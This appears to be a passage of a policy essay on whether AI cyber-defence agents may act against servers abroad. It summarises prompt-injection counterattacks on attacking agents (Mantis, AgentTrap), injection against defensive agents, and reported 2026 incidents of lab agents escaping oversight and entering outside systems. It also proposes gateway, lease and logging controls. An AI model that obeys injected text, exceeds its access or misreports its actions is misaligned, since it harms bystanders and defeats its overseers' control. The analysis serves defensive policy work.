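Cyber Command has ruled out full autonomy. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026) that the command is testing different levels of human oversight but would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He thinks existing military rules are enough to keep AI systems away from hospitals and schools, as long as the command proves beforehand that a model works as intended.

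### The argument from speed

The case for giving agents standing authority abroad starts with the speed of attackers' agents. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses a language model to automate an intrusion, from finding weaknesses to copying data. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, in less than three hours. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that attackers had used ARTEX against organizations worldwide since at least August. On December 1, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were also using similar tools.

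The underlying models have also improved quickly. Just Security (2026) cites tests by Irregular, an AI security company, in which leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 but solved 60 percent by late fall. The FBI's cases show that attackers already benefit from AI, though test scores do not translate directly into successful break-ins.

Defenders may adopt AI agents more slowly than attackers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects this because attackers are more willing to take risks and accept collateral damage. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that bureaucratic compliance procedures give attackers a temporary advantage. Both are good reasons to let defenders act faster, but neither shows that they need to act outside the networks they protect.

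The number of attacks is a more direct argument for letting agents act outside the network. Pugh said the Army began Project Griffin by asking how it could respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once. No official could review each of thousands of responses, so a government that wanted to disrupt every attacker at its source would have to let software make many of the decisions. Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, who once led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, said AI will strain persistent engagement because the military designed it for a few sophisticated adversaries. She still wants American forces to keep "sparring as far away from our territory as we can". Agents are an obvious way to do that against many more opponents, although she did not propose it in the remarks Axios quoted.

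Acting outside the network could also protect other victims. A hospital that isolates its own computers stops one attack, but the attacker's agent can move on to the next hospital. The FBI described a supply-chain compromise affecting customers of a ConnectWise cloud backup service, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organizations. Disabling whatever server directed those attempts might have protected all of them.

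The same example shows why speed is dangerous. An attack that arrives through a supplier can look as if the supplier launched it, so an agent that struck back at the apparent source could disable another victim. By early November researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet. An agent could probably attack them very quickly, but some may belong to legitimate testers, because ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, the kind that companies use to test their own defenses.

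### Counterattacking through the attacker's agent

AI-run attacks give defenders a new way to reach the attacking computer without tracing it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses prompt injection, which exploits the tendency of language models to obey instructions hidden in text they are only supposed to read.

Mantis sets up a decoy, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw. When a visitor exploits the decoy, it returns a message that is invisible to a person on an ordinary screen but that an agent will read. The message congratulates the agent on having almost broken in and tells it what to do next. Mantis waits for the exploit because it is evidence of hostile intent, and because agents proved easier to manipulate once they had made some progress.

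The defender chooses between two traps for the attacker's AI agent. In the "tarpit", the agent searches an endless set of fake folders on the defender's server, which wastes the attacker's money. In the "counterstrike", the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. Models often recognized such a command as malicious when they saw it directly, so the researchers hid it in a file and had the agent download and run the file.

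The researchers tested Mantis against three publicly available attack agents, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The targets were three practice machines, each containing a "flag" for the attacker to steal, and the researchers ran each combination ten times. The defense succeeded if the attacker failed to get the flag and also fell into the trap. In the main tests, Mantis succeeded in about 95 percent of runs, and the attackers captured the flag in less than 3 percent.

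The targets were "very easy" machines, which made the defense harder because an agent could find the real weakness before it noticed the decoy. A more serious limitation is that all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested a similar idea on newer models. They placed a fake entry point beside a real, vulnerable one in a web application. Their controller, itself a language model, adapted the fake responses to the attacking agent's behavior and eventually requested an API key, a credential that gives software access to an online service. The counterattack succeeded if the agent submitted its operator's key. They tested eight attack agents with two models each and ran each combination three times.

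The table adds up the published results. The Mantis rows cover only the file-server decoy, which the researchers used with both traps.

| Study | Defense | Attacker reached the real target | Trap or counterattack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues (2024) | None | 134 of 150 runs | n/a |
| | Tarpit | 5 of 150 | 143 of 150 |
| | Counterstrike | 0 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 46 of 48 | n/a |
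| | Fixed fake response | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| | Counterattack after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| | AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

In the 2024 study, the tarpit ran only on the defender's own server and protected the flag in 145 of 150 runs, while the counterstrike protected it in all 150. Five more runs are a small gain for taking control of someone else's computer. The counterstrike might also have yielded intelligence or stopped the attacker from moving on to other victims, but the experiment did not measure either effect.

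The newer results are much less favorable to counterattack. All nine of AgentTrap's successes came from two of the eight agents. The three agents running on Anthropic's Claude models gave up no keys in 18 runs because the models identified the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another agent, Strix, was safe because it ran its hacking tools in a sandbox that could not reach the key. The two studies used different traps, so comparing them does not show how much models have improved, and each combination was run only three times. But any operator can copy Strix's design, and the attackers that a government most wants to disrupt are the most likely to do so.

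Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, showed that agents can skip likely honeypots and focus on other machines. Another attack agent correctly identified 97 percent of open-source honeypots when given a list of telltale signs, compared with 19 percent without it.

Mantis solves part of the attribution problem because the computer that opens the connection is the one that ran the command, rather than just the last relay in the victim's logs. But that computer may still belong to an innocent owner or to a cloud company with other customers. A counterstrike also creates the kind of unauthorized access that the 2015 act excludes. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and ran their experiments in isolated environments.

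Two of Mantis's developers have since worked on a milder approach. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) describe counterstrikes like Mantis's as a form of hack-back and not generally applicable. Their decoys require an attacking agent to write some text, such as an explanation of a system change, before giving it fake credentials. Differences in wording help reveal which language model the agent uses. The method identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time, and agents that the researchers told to hide their identity still left useful clues.

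This identifies the attacker's software but not the attacker, and unrelated gangs may use the same model. Identifying the software could still help defenders follow it across several attacks or test their own protections against it. The Army plans something similar to the tarpit. Pugh said a later project would use agents to lure intruders away from the Army's most valuable systems and make them waste their computing budget.

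### When attackers deceive the defender's agent

Prompt injection can also work against defensive agents, which have to read text that an attacker may have written, including file names, log entries and the malware itself. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that searched for effective hidden instructions and found some that misled even the most robust models. Warnings do not reliably prevent this. One of the agents that gave AgentTrap its key had explicit instructions to check responses for malicious content.

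The damage a deceived agent can do depends on what it is allowed to do. An attacker who tricks an agent confined to a hospital's network might get it to disconnect important computers, which could be very serious. If the agent may also disable machines abroad, the attacker can choose whose machines it disables. The Olympic Destroyer malware contained forged evidence meant to mislead human analysts. If the counterattack were automatic, a forger would need to deceive only the agent.

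An agent that enters an attacker's server is even worse off, because the attacker can control almost everything the agent reads there. If it carries credentials for its owner's systems, it could lose them the same way the attack agents did.

Defensive agents might also start fighting each other. Suppose an attacker uses a computer at a shipping company to break into a bank. The bank's agent disables the computer, and the shipping company's agent detects an intrusion from the bank and strikes back. Each agent is responding to a real intrusion, and by the time a person looks at the logs, both companies may have lost much more than the original attacker could have taken. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists weak protection against escalation as a main limitation of systems in which agents adapt to each other. It also cites Knack and Burke's finding that defensive agents can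 contain threats rapidly but need explicit authorization boundaries for irreversible actions.

Mistakes can also spread quickly. A human operator who disables the wrong server may notice before attacking another, but a thousand copies of the same agent can share the same fault. Crowell & Moring, writing about the August program for companies, warns that using agents in offensive operations makes actions beyond the approved limits more likely, which could expose a company to lawsuits or the loss of its bond "at machine speed". Human operators make serious mistakes too. Snowden claimed that in 2012 the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack it, temporarily crippling the country's internet access.

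In 2026, agents belonging to leading AI laboratories escaped human oversight and entered outside organizations' systems without permission, which DefenseScoop cites as one reason for deep concern about the technology. These incidents do not show how often a well-supervised defensive agent would do the same. But the laboratories knew their agents better than most customers will, and an agent whose job includes entering foreign computers needs the tools and network access that would make it harmful if it exceeded its limits.

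Even some supporters of using AI against attackers want a person to stay involved. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025), on using AI to help identify attackers covertly, recommends preset rules, human oversight and complete logs. It warns that a foreign government might mistake even a passive agent for an active intrusion. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, accepts that governments should use companies' capabilities but wants governments to keep authority and accountability. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that existing rules lack safeguards for autonomous defenses whose effects cross borders.

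*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* puts more weight on offensive skill. It criticizes developers for restricting what models may do instead of building systems that can actively thwart attacks. That criticism may be right, but it doesn't settle where those systems should operate. For example, a hospital's agent could use every available hacking technique solely to find weaknesses in the hospital's own network.

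### Containment inside and disruption outside

The FBI's three-hour figure supports fast containment much more strongly than fast action abroad. Software can lock an account within seconds of detecting misuse, without knowing who the attacker is. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, similarly said in OODA Loop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter* that AI has made attacks incredibly fast but that they still follow the same basic steps, so traditional defenses remain the best response.

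Disabling the Dutch server would do less for the hospital that night. It would help only if the ransomware still needed instructions, and isolating the infected computers would cut them off from the server anyway. The agent would also need to know who else uses the server and whether the police are watching it, which it may be unable to find out from the hospital. Disabling the server would help other victims, but perhaps only briefly. TrickBot's operators undid most of Cyber Command's work within a day, and an attacker whose agents can set up replacement servers may recover even faster.

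Containment cannot recover stolen records, and an intruder who already has administrator privileges may switch off the defending agent. These limits are reasons to act earlier inside the network. Acting quickly against systems abroad after a theft gains little, because the thief has probably copied the records elsewhere.

Floods of traffic are the clearest exception. They can fill a victim's internet connection before the victim's own equipment can filter them, so someone has to act outside the victim's network. But striking back at the senders' addresses is a poor remedy because they may be forged, and the victim's internet provider can discard the traffic without entering any computer.

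Agents can still use their speed outside the network by asking others to act. The hospital's agent could collect the logs, find the hosting company and the right police contact, and send both a precise report within a minute or two of the first alarm. As Microsoft found with TrickBot, a cooperative provider can act within minutes. The provider can check who rents the machine and has the right to disconnect it. Some hosts will ignore the report, especially those whose business is protecting criminals. But the authorities often know these hosts already, so an official has time to consider an operation against them before the next attack.

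## Which limits on human delegation would work for an AI agent?

An official who approves an operation against a host in advance might want an agent to carry it out when the next attack starts. The official would then have to write down what the agent may do. Governments already limit delegated authority through named targets, ceilings on effects, written approval, consultation, notice afterwards, a duty to stop, bonds and expiry dates. These limits work on human officers because they use judgment, fear punishment and have superiors who can correct them. An agent has no career or money to lose, and nobody yet knows how far to trust its judgment.

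### Expiry and named targets

Expiry is the easiest limit to transfer to an AI agent. An officer stops when a delegation lapses because acting without authority could end his career, though he may misread the date or assume that somebody will renew it. An agent's operators can enforce the date without relying on the agent to comply. They can send all its traffic through a gateway, a separate program that passes only permitted connections, and set it to block those connections when the delegation expires.

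However, the agent's effects may outlast its permission. A setting it changed on a foreign server an hour before its permission expired would stay changed. Software engineers handle similar problems with a lease, a right that lapses unless its holder keeps renewing it. A small program on the foreign server could block connections only while it received a signal from the defender every few minutes, so the server would recover automatically if the signals stopped.

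A gateway can also check every connection against a list of addresses, more strictly than any officer would. But hosting companies reassign addresses between customers, so an address that belonged to a gang in March may belong to a florist in April. An officer who saw the florist's website would probably hesitate, knowing the list was meant for the gang, while the gateway would let the agent proceed. Officials could name the gang instead of its addresses, but then someone would have to decide whether each new server belonged to the gang, which is the attribution problem again.

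The gateway also monitors only the connection to the first machine. In the hospital case, one command on the Dutch server could reach all 2,000 hijacked routers, but the gateway would record only a permitted connection to a listed address. The operators therefore also have to restrict what the agent can send, for example to a few commands they have tested. This removes much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive but makes their behavior far easier to predict.

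Any gateway can fail, and an agent with hacking skills is harder to contain than ordinary software. In 2026, some laboratories' agents entered outside systems even though the laboratories had meant to confine them.

### Ceilings, consultation and the duty to stop

Some limits on effects can be written as numbers or lists of allowed actions. Operators can exclude deletion, cap an interruption at four hours and allow one server per attack. The August program for companies bars operations likely to cause death or serious injury, which is harder to enforce because people rely on general knowledge to apply it. An analyst who finds appointment letters on a server will suspect that a clinic depends on it, and may ask a colleague before going on.

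A language model can often draw the same inference, but an official who relies on it needs to know how often it fails, and rare failures take a lot of testing to measure. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a dangerous operation with probability p. Its chance of passing n independent test cases without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing any given case, it has about a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 cases in a row. Officials would need to test it on about 3,000 cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent. For each case, somebody would have to know who would have been hurt, and some cases would have to include evidence doctored by an attacker. There are far too few known government operations to supply these cases.

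Superiors trust an officer without testing him 3,000 times because they have watched him work for years, and because he can explain a bad decision afterwards and lose his command over it. For an agent, officials would do better to replace the phrase with a condition analysts can verify beforehand, such as that only the gang uses the server. Such a condition would rule out some harmless operations.

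Consultation works among people partly because they can be vague. A CIA officer can tell a colleague with the right clearance to leave a server alone without explaining why. For AI agents, agencies could speed this up by sharing a list of off-limits servers and having the gateway block any address on it. But each refusal would reveal information about the list, so an agent that submitted thousands of addresses, perhaps because an attacker had deceived it, could expose which servers American agencies were secretly reading. The agencies would have to limit the number of queries and perhaps mix in some false refusals. A list also can't replace negotiation. During Operation Glowing Symphony, the agencies' objections led Cyber Command to adjust its plan, whereas software could only report the conflict and leave officials to settle it.

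A person who exceeds an order often notices that something looks wrong, but an agent that has misread its task may not, because the misreading also makes its actions look correct. The gateway therefore has to detect the breach and end the operation. Stopping halfway can also do harm if it leaves a server half-changed, so the operators need a tested way to restore the machine, which the lease provides.

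Someone must also be able to shut the agent off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an AI directive that President Trump signed on June 5, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The model's maker therefore cannot serve as an independent emergency stop. Officials may not be able to rely on restrictions built into the model either, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a Pentagon order for a policy that would make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The military would have to build and control the limits itself.

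### Approval, notice and bonds

A signature works as a limit because an official has to pause, put their name to the decision and take the blame if it goes wrong. An agent's operators can easily copy the technical part with a gateway that stays closed until the official signs with a digital key that the agent cannot reach.

An official who has to approve each request is the weak point. If 1,000 requests arrived at once and he spent five minutes on each, he would need 83 hours. He would soon start approving them unread, or rely on the agent's own summaries, which may draw on text the attacker wrote. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI-assisted targeting in the strikes on Iran, where faster planning may leave lawyers under severe time pressure. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in the CCDCOE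 volume *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, argue that having a person second-guess every step would defeat the purpose of autonomy. It makes more sense for officials to approve the targets and the list of commands beforehand, when they have time to read them.

A requirement to report actions afterward may be the one limit that an agent's operators could meet better than a human unit. People tend to omit or play down their mistakes in reports. A gateway can record all of the agent's commands and send the record immediately. The report should come from the gateway because a language model can describe its own actions incorrectly.

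Notice is useful only if somebody reads it. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

A bond has no effect on an agent, but it can make the company that runs the agent more careful. However, bonds were designed for the number of operations that people can carry out. If an agent exceeds its limits once in every 1,000 operations, a company that runs 20 operations a year has about a 2 percent chance of a breach that year, and a company that runs 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. The larger company would have good reason to tighten its controls, or to hide the breach.

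That calculation assumes mistakes are independent. Copies of one agent can share a fault, so a company might go months without a breach and then have hundreds in one night. A flat bond of $1 million would cost the company the same whether it had damaged one stranger's server or 300. Officials could instead base the bond on the number of machines the agents can reach.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

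The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, already sets rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding.

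None of this applies to a cyber agent, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original 2012 version had a similar exclusion, which Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) took as a sign that the military wanted agile responses to computer threats. Liivoja and Väljataga cite another explanation from the military analyst Paul Scharre, that the drafters were short of time and did not want to complicate an already difficult subject. If Scharre is right, the exclusion did not reflect a judgment that software needs less human control than a missile.

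In June 2026 the White House ordered the secretary of war to update the directive by September 3 and called for a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House did not mention the cyber exclusion. There is no public sign of a revised directive, so the exclusion appears to still stand.

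The debate over the revision has mostly concerned physical weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon may relax its thresholds for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep people in control of lethal ones. If so, cyber agents would probably face the looser thresholds even if the revision covered them. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

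Deleting the exclusion would do less than it seems. The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend an occupied installation against attacks that are urgent or arrive in overwhelming numbers, as long as the systems target objects and not people. The weapon does not have to be at the installation. The Pentagon could use almost exactly those words to describe an agent that disables servers attacking a base. But unlike an incoming missile, an attacking server may belong to a bystander.

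If the review did apply, keeping up with language models would be difficult. A weapon needs new approval when its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, and developers replace their models every few months. Officials would have to decide which replacements counted as substantial changes, or keep using an old model while attackers used newer ones.

The directive requires appropriate human judgment and sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstated this by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive also does not cover cyber operations, so Cyber Command's promise never to use a tool without a person in the loop is its own policy, which a later commander could change.

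Including cyber agents would also add work for a small staff. KJZZ reports that the division in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts as of February. Four of the 10 officials in the watchdog's survey said their projects' requirements did not match those guidelines, although some projects were at an early stage.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

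If an agent disables the wrong server, the state that deployed it would probably owe compensation for the damage, just as it would for a human operator's error. Liivoja and Väljataga add that a plea of honest mistake is especially doubtful if other states regard the technology as inherently unpredictable. A government that had warned its own operators that the agent might behave unexpectedly would have an even weaker excuse. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper for the Australian Army's research center, finds that autonomy raises few new legal issues but makes violations more likely, because AI-enabled tools are more prone to unintended effects.

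Punishing an individual is harder. Liivoja and Väljataga argue that using an autonomous tool is always a human decision, for which a person can be held responsible. But international criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and an officer whose agent exceeded its limits is more likely to have been careless or reckless. A developer, a tester and the officer who wrote the instructions may all have contributed to the error. Commanders can be liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but lawyers disagree about whether a program can count as a subordinate.

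Those rules concern war crimes, so they would not cover an operation against a criminal's server in peacetime. American hacking offenses also depend mainly on intent. If an agent made an error in the hospital case, the United States would probably compensate the Dutch and nobody would be punished.

Officials can narrow this gap by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong, as the Pentagon has done for programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 8, that keeps developers fully accountable for code an AI system writes. They must treat such code as unverified, record the models and versions they used, and have a person approve any change that affects security or safety. An agent that wrote a new script during an operation to disable a foreign server would be producing security-critical code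 without that review. A fixed menu of commands avoids this because people can review each one in advance.

There is also a legal reason for a menu. Liivoja and Väljataga argue that offensive tools are often easier to assess than defensive ones, because operators build them for one occasion and lawyers can study that occasion. A defensive system that acts in other people's networks chooses the target, moment and method by itself, and different bodies of law may govern those choices in peace and in war.

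### A grant for the hospital case

An American official who wanted to let an agent act against the Dutch server could write a narrow grant. Suppose that the Netherlands has agreed to short interruptions of this kind, that the president has delegated the mission, and that the security company passed on the server's address a week earlier. The grant might read:

1. The duty officer at Cyber Command may run the agent to interrupt a ransomware attack in progress on an American hospital, and answers for what it does.
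2. The agent may act only on listed control servers in countries that have agreed to such operations. Analysts must reconfirm each server every 24 hours from two independent sources, and must have found that only one customer uses it.
3. At least two of the hospital's computers must have contacted the server in the past ten minutes.
4. The agent must first ask the hosting company and the national police to isolate the server. If either objects, it may not act. If neither answers within ten minutes, it may.
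5. The gateway must refuse any server on the agencies' shared list.
6. The agent may only block the server's connections, under a lease that ends after four hours, or five minutes after the gateway stops renewing it. It may not read, copy or delete files, run any other command, or touch a relay.
7. All copies of the agent together may act on one server per attack and three per day. No copy may respond to an action against itself.
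8. If the server's replies differ from those the operators saw in testing, the gateway must end the lease and alert the duty officer.
9. The gateway must send its log at once to the duty officer, the national police and the hosting company.
10. The grant ends after 30 days, or earlier if the secretary of defense withdraws it.

The menu includes no action for breaking into a server, so Cyber Command would need access to each server before listing it. Getting that access takes preparation and rules out servers the gang set up that night. It also gives analysts a chance to inspect the servers.

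Suppose the gang's server is a virtual one on the same physical computer as a Dutch clinic's appointment system. The block affects only the gang's virtual server, and the clinic notices nothing. But if the gang has broken into the clinic's own server and controls the botnet from there, the clinic is the machine's only customer. The agent would satisfy clause 2 and take the clinic offline for up to four hours. If the hospital is on the American East Coast, 3 a.m. there is 9 a.m. in the Netherlands, when patients are arriving.

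The clause fails because the official used "one customer" as a convenient proxy for the real requirement, that nobody innocent depends on the machine. Analysts with access would probably have seen patient records and kept the server off the list, so the official should explicitly require them to make that judgment. The agent cannot make it because clause 6 forbids it to read the files. The hosting company also knows who its customer is, but clause 4 lets the agent proceed if the company does not answer in time.

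The attackers plant a false trail by programming the hospital's infected computers to contact a server belonging to an innocent Dutch shipping firm, hoping that the agent will disable it. The trail satisfies clause 3, but the agent does nothing because the firm's server is not on the list. To succeed, the attackers would have to deceive the analysts days earlier through two sources at once. They could do that if both sources depended on the same planted evidence, as with Olympic Destroyer. Reconfirming the server every 24 hours would then only repeat the mistake.

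It would be much easier for the gang to trick the agent into doing nothing. It could put a fake clinic website on its own server or send the agent a forged objection from the Dutch police. Digital signatures would expose the forged objection, but analysts would have to recognize that the website was fake. If they failed, the hospital would lose only the outside help and could still isolate its own computers.

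German police have had an agent on the same server for a month, copying the gang's messages. The server is not on the American agencies' list. The Dutch police may know about the Germans, but nobody in their office answers within ten minutes, so the American agent blocks the connections. The Germans lose sight of the gang for up to four hours. The gang notices the interruption, abandons the server and deletes its messages elsewhere. Cyber Command can undo the block, but doing so would not restore the investigation.

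The agent could not have detected the conflict by inspecting the other tool, because police and criminal tools both hide and look much the same to an outsider. Defenders could leave a recognizable mark on machines they have entered, but the gang might find it and learn that someone was watching, or copy it to scare defenders away. If the other agent belonged to a private company that treated the block as an attack, it might strike back. Clause 7 would then prevent a long exchange by forbidding the American agent to respond.

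A better remedy is a register, run by the Dutch police, in which any verified defender records a claim to a server before touching it. Software could answer a query in seconds, even when the duty officer was asleep. But the United States would have to tell the Dutch about servers it was secretly reading, and agencies have resisted such disclosures before, even to allies.

Without a register, the official could change clause 4 so that silence counts as a refusal. That would protect the German investigation, and also the clinic if its host didn't answer. It would also leave the agent little to do, because a hosting company that agrees can usually disconnect the server itself. The agent would still be useful when the Dutch police agree but the host ignores them.
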